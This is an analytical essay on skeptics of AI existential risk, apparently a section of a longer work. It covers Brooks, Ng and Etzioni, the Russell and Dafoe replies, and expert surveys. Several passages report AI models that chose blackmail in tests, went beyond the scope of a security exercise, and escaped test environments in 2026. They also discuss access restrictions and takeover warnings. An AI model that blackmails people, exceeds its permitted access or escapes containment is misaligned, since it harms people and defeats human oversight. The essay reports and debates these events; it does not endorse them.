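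The 2017 essay comes closest to Bostrom in a passage on machines that are superhumanly good at getting things done but do not share human values. Brooks allowed that mild versions exist. For example, people who have just bought a plane ticket see advertisements for flights to the same city because somebody designed the advertising system's evaluation function badly. But he rejected the paperclip example outright. He quoted one of its proponents, whom he left unnamed "as an act of generosity". The proponent had written that such a machine might invent incredible technologies while its decisions remained "just plain dumb". The sentence comes from Russell's 2015 essay for Edge.

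Brooks argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had given it could never do so "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems". He called the contrary view just plain dumb.

Russell answered Brooks by name in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which IEEE Spectrum excerpted as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Russell accepts that the machine may know it is causing problems for people. But if the best plan for achieving its goal harms them, the goal must have left out something they value, so the machine has no reason to treat the harm as a problem. He adds that making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

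As with Davis, understanding human values is not the same as following them. But Brooks also wrote that "we would never get to" such a machine. Engineers build products in stages, and customers complain about products that ignore what they want. Russell partly agreed. His 2015 essay lists commercial incentives among the reasons for optimism, along with the enormous written record of human attitudes. He thought learning human values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He proposed that machines infer people's wants from their behavior. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner values coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

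Brooks had picked a fairly hopeful opponent in Russell. They disagreed about whether ordinary product development would solve the problem or whether it needed its own research. Russell called the machine that Brooks thought impossible "inevitable", but this holds only for a machine that pursues a fixed objective, a design Russell wanted the field to abandon.

### Weaker machines and slow deployment

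Brooks complained that people imagine superintelligence the way Hollywood does, as one new thing in a world that is otherwise the same. In *Blade Runner*, for example, the detective calls an almost human robot from a pay phone. Brooks argued that annoying machines would come first, then grumpy ones, then machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the evil superintelligence. People would have plenty of practice and would change both the machines and the world along the way.

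This has partly come true. The models that chose blackmail in tests, or went beyond the permitted scope of a security exercise, were troublesome machines well short of superintelligence, and developers changed their training in response. But Bostrom had considered a gradual history like this one. In his version, people learn from early accidents that smarter systems cause fewer of them, so they trust the system that is smart enough to hide its intentions. Brooks's argument works if each generation of machines reveals the faults of the next and there is enough time between generations to fix them.

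Brooks also thought that nearly everyone underestimates how long new technology takes to spread. Factories around the world still relied on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and changing how information flowed through a factory took weeks of consultants and rewiring. One big manufacturer of this equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. Brooks therefore called the idea of a paperclip AI taking over the supply chain "a nutty fantasy", because people would still have to deal with physical wiring for decades.

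Brooks's best evidence was self-driving cars. A German team had driven a van autonomously for 20 kilometres on a public freeway in 1987, and Brooks thought real deployment might come four to six decades later. That estimate looks about right. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) reports that Waymo, the American market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its cars still depend on people who advise them remotely and gig workers who come to shut doors that passengers leave open.

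In August, Brooks (2026) extended the argument to software in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He says software typically takes twenty years or more to reach wide use. When a reader suggested that generative AI was shortening these cycles, he replied that everyone thinks their own time is different. He is probably right about businesses that have to reorganize around new software, but chatbots reached a mass audience within about three years.

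Slow adoption would delay an AI that needed factories, but it offers less protection against one that works through the internet from a data centre, since it can use equipment other people have already installed. Developers also use new models before customers do.

### Horses and proofs

Russell wanted research on proving mathematically that an AI system's goals match those of people. Brooks called this "a vain hope". He wrote that large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, so nobody would prove much about a large AI system. He added that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own, even though "we had not a single theorem about horses".

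The remark about 1,000-line programs was too strong even in 2017. Researchers had already proved important security properties of seL4, an operating system kernel several times that length, though this took 20 person-years and depended on assumptions about the hardware.

These proofs cover software properties that can be defined exactly, such as the absence of memory errors, but not an AI's goals. Nobody has an exact definition of "does what people would want", and a neural network consists of billions of learned numbers, with no line of code that specifies its goal. Brooks's doubt about proving that an AI has good goals therefore still applies.

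The comparison to horses is less convincing. It shows that people can live safely with animals much stronger than themselves, but people have always planned better than horses. A closer comparison would put people in the horse's position, as the worse planners.

### Brooks's own scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. In the latest review, he says that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that its key paper already existed. Both parts came true, but he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

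One claim in Brooks's 2017 essay has proved completely wrong. He wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and used this to argue that AI was a long way from improving itself. Language models now write and correct programs much longer than a page, which is far beyond such a student. Brooks credits coding assistants with "real progress" but calls the field narrow. Even if it is narrow, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on it more than on almost any other.

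Brooks's remaining predictions are mostly about robots and other systems with a continuous existence. He expects no such system to reach the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot to seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none to understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050. Even if he is right about all three, that would not settle the dispute, because Bostrom's argument requires a system that plans well, and such a system need not resemble an animal.

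Brooks predicts that by 2036 developers will have surrounded language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He is thinking mainly of invented citations and bad advice, not of a machine taking over. Even so, he expects much of the important work of the next decade to go into controlling what AI systems say and do.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison comes from an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Responding to warnings from Musk and Hawking, he said he saw no realistic path from the software people like him were building to software that would "turn evil". When the reporter asked about sentient AI in forty years' time, Ng gave no date but said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse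 than people who had read a fraction of it.

Ng said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, Mars might have colonies, pollution and people dying of it, but working on that now was not productive. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know.

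By March 2016 Ng had shortened the remark. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him at a San Francisco conference: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In the earlier interview he had been explaining his own choice of work, but the short version sounds like a judgment of everyone who worries. He added that he did not object to committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to join one. On both occasions he thought job losses were the more pressing problem.

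Ng claimed both that the danger was very distant and that work on it now would be unproductive. Either could be true without the other. Cryptographers began designing codes to resist quantum computers long before anyone could build one that threatened existing codes. On the other hand, a danger only ten years away might be impossible to prepare for if nobody knew what form it would take.

Stuart Russell replied mainly to the claim that superhuman AI was too distant to worry about. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He also thought Ng's analogy to overpopulation on Mars was false, since no one was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending huge sums on more capable AI.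 He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the objection that it was too early to worry, but a weaker answer to the objection that researchers could not yet work on the problem productively. Engineers know what an asteroid is made of and can calculate its path decades ahead. In 2015, nobody knew what human-level AI would look like, so Ng could fairly have asked what the researchers were supposed to work on.

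Ng's doubt was reasonable about some of the safety research of the time, but not all of it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, published a way to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour, and developers later used it to turn language models into helpful chatbots. Much of the more abstract mathematics that MIRI was doing in the same years has had little effect on how anyone trains a model.

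Ng's forecast of hundreds of years has done worse. He admitted that he was guessing, and nobody has built a superintelligence, but models that chose blackmail in tests appeared about ten years after the interview. His argument from translation was half right. Language models still learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they do not learn as people do. But they translate well, and they are deep neural networks trained by much the same methods that Ng was using in 2015.

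## Oren Etzioni's survey and the reply by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell

Oren Etzioni was the only one of the four skeptics who surveyed other AI researchers and published the results. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen formed Etzioni's institute in 2014 to focus on AI's benefits. According to *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a 2016 Scientific American interview with Etzioni, the institute was also meant to counter alarming messages about the technology. The survey is the best-known part of Etzioni's case, but he had already made a more philosophical argument in December 2014.

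### Intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni's 2014 essay, which a blog reposted as *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), rejected the popular fear of AI because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that expecting a smart computer to form its own goals is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. To show that intelligence and autonomy are separate, he cited computer viruses, which act on their own without being intelligent, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had no wish to try *Wheel of Fortune*. In a 2017 lecture, Etzioni described AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, as "a fancy calculator" that didn't know it had won.

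The distinction is sound, and Bostrom would accept it, since the orthogonality thesis also implies that intelligence does not supply goals. But in the paperclip example, the AI's owners give it a goal and it chooses the means. The practical question is whether people will let capable systems choose their own means and act on them. People have an obvious commercial reason to do so, because software that does a job saves more work than software that explains how to do it.

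Etzioni has since helped to build such software as a co-founder of Vercept, whose agent reads the user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out the task. GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026) describes how he grew tired of following ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions and asked it, "Do you work for me, or do I work for you?" He still calls agents "power tools" and complains that they can save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

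Etzioni had also written about the dangers of software agents long before Bostrom's book. He co-wrote a widely read paper on AI safety in 1994, as a reader pointed out in *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a forum discussion of the essay. One of the paper's examples was an agent that is told to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files, a small case of the badly specified objectives that worry Stuart Russell.

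Etzioni also wrote in the essay that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid striking the Earth and annihilating us. Asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction arrive roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any 25-year period is about 1 in 4 million. He was presumably exaggerating, but he offered little evidence for being even nearly that confident. In the extracts on UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a page from his university department, he points out that programs could not yet pass science tests for fourth-graders. That was true, and it is a reason to doubt that human-level AI was close in 2014, but it does not justify putting the odds of reaching it by 2039 at one in millions.

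### One question to 193 fellows

In March 2016 the main professional association for AI researchers, the AAAI, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 responses, a rate of 41%. Converted from percentages to people, they were:

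- in the next 10 years: 0
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 6 (7.5%)
- in more than 25 years: 54 (67.5%)
- never: 20 (25%)

Etzioni combined the last two groups, 74 people in total, and wrote that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By 2019 the magazine had softened the headline on its site to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

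Both versions go well beyond the fellows' answers. A reader can get from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat" only by assuming that nobody can foresee anything more than 25 years off and that nothing so distant can be a threat. The fellows had agreed to neither assumption. Etzioni also quoted some of their written comments, which BioEdge, a bioethics news site, repeated. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries. Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump.

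Some researchers of the same standing had publicly expressed a different view. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list compiled in 2015, includes David McAllester, an AAAI fellow who thought machines would inevitably one day design smarter versions of themselves.

### The earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom

Etzioni objected that Bostrom relied on opinion surveys for his dates. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the main one, questioning four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, how soon superintelligence would follow, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results.

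| Group | Answered | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
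| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The last column combines two of the response options, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The two figures were 13% and 8% for the most-cited researchers, and 12% and 24% for people at the AGI conferences.

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. Respondents could name any year up to 5000, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The averages also exclude 28 people who said the chance would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

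### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Dafoe and Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine in November 2016 with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They accused him of ignoring the main argument of *Superintelligence*, which does not depend on superintelligence being near, and of attacking Bostrom personally while claiming to dispute his data.

Dafoe and Russell began by objecting that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, while Bostrom had asked about the outcome. Yet according to the subtitle of Etzioni's article, few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat. Russell himself had taken part in the survey and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried.

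Dafoe and Russell also rejected the idea that a danger more than 25 years away can be ignored. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They joked that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since 60 of the 80 had given a date. "Inevitable" is too strong, because respondents could expect superintelligence without thinking it must happen, but this reading fits the answers at least as well as Etzioni's does.

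Dafoe and Russell thought the two surveys agreed. A researcher might, for example, give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 25 years and a 50% chance within 40. If she had to choose one of Etzioni's options, she would tick "more than 25 years", because she thinks it 90% likely that superintelligence will not arrive sooner. If she also thinks there is a one in five chance that it would be catastrophic, she puts the chance of such a catastrophe within 40 years at 10% (0.5 × 0.2), which most people would find alarming. Etzioni would have placed her in the same category as a researcher who expected superintelligence to take centuries. On Müller and Bostrom's form, she could have given all of these probabilities.

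The two surveys' actual figures are also largely compatible. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI, 34 years after Etzioni's survey, and only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Someone with those views would choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. But Dafoe and Russell slightly overstated the agreement when they called the results "entirely consistent". A quarter of Etzioni's fellows said "never", whereas only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%. The gap may exist because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than human-level AI, or because the fellows were more skeptical.

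Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that Bostrom expects enormous benefits if people can control AI. They compared the complaint to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because power stations might produce cheap electricity. They are right that AI's benefits are no reason to avoid studying its dangers, but benefits do matter when deciding whether to delay a technology. Etzioni had warned in 2014 that constraining AI because of unjustified fears could cause deaths.

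Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers" and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the 100 answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and Dafoe and Russell should have told readers how small the group was. Their claim also needs checking, because Müller and Bostrom's paper does not report how many respondents gave at least 15%. It gives the means for the two outcomes, which add up to 21%, but the figure would be almost the same if six people answered 100% and the other 23 answered zero. The claim may well be correct, since Dafoe and Russell mention a detailed analysis of their own, and Müller and Bostrom say they put the raw data online, on the site that hosts PT-AI's *Questionnaire Results*.

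Etzioni replied briefly on 2 November. He apologized for quoting the comparison to Trump and said that Bostrom had graciously accepted an apology by email. He was glad that all three of them wanted claims about AI risk to rest on data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not explain how a question about dates could show what experts thought about danger.

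### What remains of Etzioni's case

Etzioni's survey had the better sample, though Müller and Bostrom's had the better questionnaire. Eighty AAAI fellows are a more useful guide to what established AI researchers think than 29 highly cited authors. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on AGI, where people are more likely than most researchers to think AGI is achievable. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that two of the groups came from, so those respondents knew who was asking. The headline result, a one in three chance of a bad outcome, depends heavily on these groups, and among the most-cited researchers the figure was closer to one in five.

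People who thought the questions were silly may also have been less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom tried to measure the problem by pressing 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. Two of the three came from the most-cited group and expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

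Etzioni was right, too, that few experts thought superintelligence was imminent. None of the 80 respondents expected it within ten years, which is a fair answer to anyone led by the headlines to expect it soon. In 2016 he told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. Bostrom could have agreed with that, but they disagreed about whether the work had to start early.

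### What researchers have said since

In mid-2016, before Etzioni's article appeared, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences answered a much longer questionnaire than his. Taken together, they forecast a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The questionnaire also summarized Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, and about 70% said it described a problem that was at least moderately important.

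In early 2017 another survey went to AI and robotics researchers who did not specialize in AGI, to test whether enthusiasts had skewed Müller and Bostrom's dates too early. The median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061, about a decade later than the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Etzioni's suspicion of the earlier sample was therefore reasonable, although the difference was modest. Members of the public who answered the same questions gave a much earlier median date, 2039.

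The largest of these surveys, in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Together, they estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found in 2022. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Etzioni's headline would be very hard to justify for this group, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

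The predicted dates are unreliable. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting. Their answers are better evidence of whether experts see a danger, which Etzioni claimed to have measured.

In a 2025 survey by an AAAI panel, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* lists the limitations behind such doubts, including difficulty with long-term planning, continual learning and the physical world. This partly supports Etzioni's caution about timing, but developers have never been restricted to scaling up current approaches, and they have already made a good deal of progress on planning.

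### The canaries

In February 2020 Etzioni asked what would show that his view was out of date. He proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that once warned coal miners of bad air. If an AI system acquired one of a few fundamental new abilities, human-level AI might be getting closer. Until then, he thought, worrying about human-level AI was a distraction from issues such as employment and discrimination. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his article with a reply to each part.

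This was a real improvement on the 2016 survey, because he committed himself to things other people could check. He named four.

Conversation is the canary that has most clearly fallen. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa could not help because it could not work out what "it" referred to. Language models now handle such sentences easily and can discuss almost any subject at length. In October 2020 Etzioni was still confident that this ability was far off. He told John Etchemendy, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), that OpenAI's GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old, and that he would begin a proper Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing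 section and 700 on mathematics.

Self-driving cars only partly meet Etzioni's requirement of human-level driving, because Waymo's driverless cars still need remote advice and do not drive everywhere a person can. Progress on AI doctors is also partial. In text consultations with actors playing patients, a Google system diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians. But doctors also examine patients and take responsibility for their care, and no AI system does this across the range Etzioni had in mind.

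Etzioni thought the most interesting "canary", or early warning sign, was a machine that could formulate its own learning problems. In 2020 people chose the problem, collected and labelled the data, and left only the "last mile" of statistics to the computer. He compared machine learning to baby penguins "fishing" when their parents bring them chewed fish. AI agents now do much of the work that people did then. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents devised the training methods, but people chose which faults to fix and which benchmarks to use, so this warning sign has been only partly met.

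Etzioni said that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that if the canaries collapse only when human-level AI is fairly near, that is late to begin work that might take many years. It compares his plan to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has started to spread.

He had also compared worry about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on any possibility, however unlikely. That objection has little force against the 5% risk that the median researcher gave in 2016, though it would be a good one against someone who put the risk at one in a billion. People insure their homes against fire, and the yearly risk of a house fire is far lower than 5%.

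Another weakness is that Etzioni chose the canaries by intuition. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) kept the idea but proposed a more systematic method, in which experts identify possible milestones and map how they depend on each other. An ability that many later advances depend on is a better warning sign than one that is only impressive.

### Etzioni in 2026

The argument about autonomy returned in the summer of 2026, when several AI systems broke out of the limits people had set. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July that their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

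In *Etzioni on AI: Murphy's Law of AI*, Etzioni called the break-ins entirely predictable and argued that better alignment would not prevent the next one. He wanted developers to restrict what an agent can access. In October he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who has warned of AI risk since 2014. Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI: Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* that they disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

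An AI system's escape can result from both human error and the system's own behavior. People may fail to restrict its access, and the system may use that access because it helps with its task, without having a will of its own in Etzioni's sense. A calculator would not try to use such access. Restricting access is sensible whether the escape is attributed to the people or the system, and Bostrom discussed it in 2014 among his methods of "capability control". He expected such limits to be useful for a while but doubted that they would contain a superintelligence.
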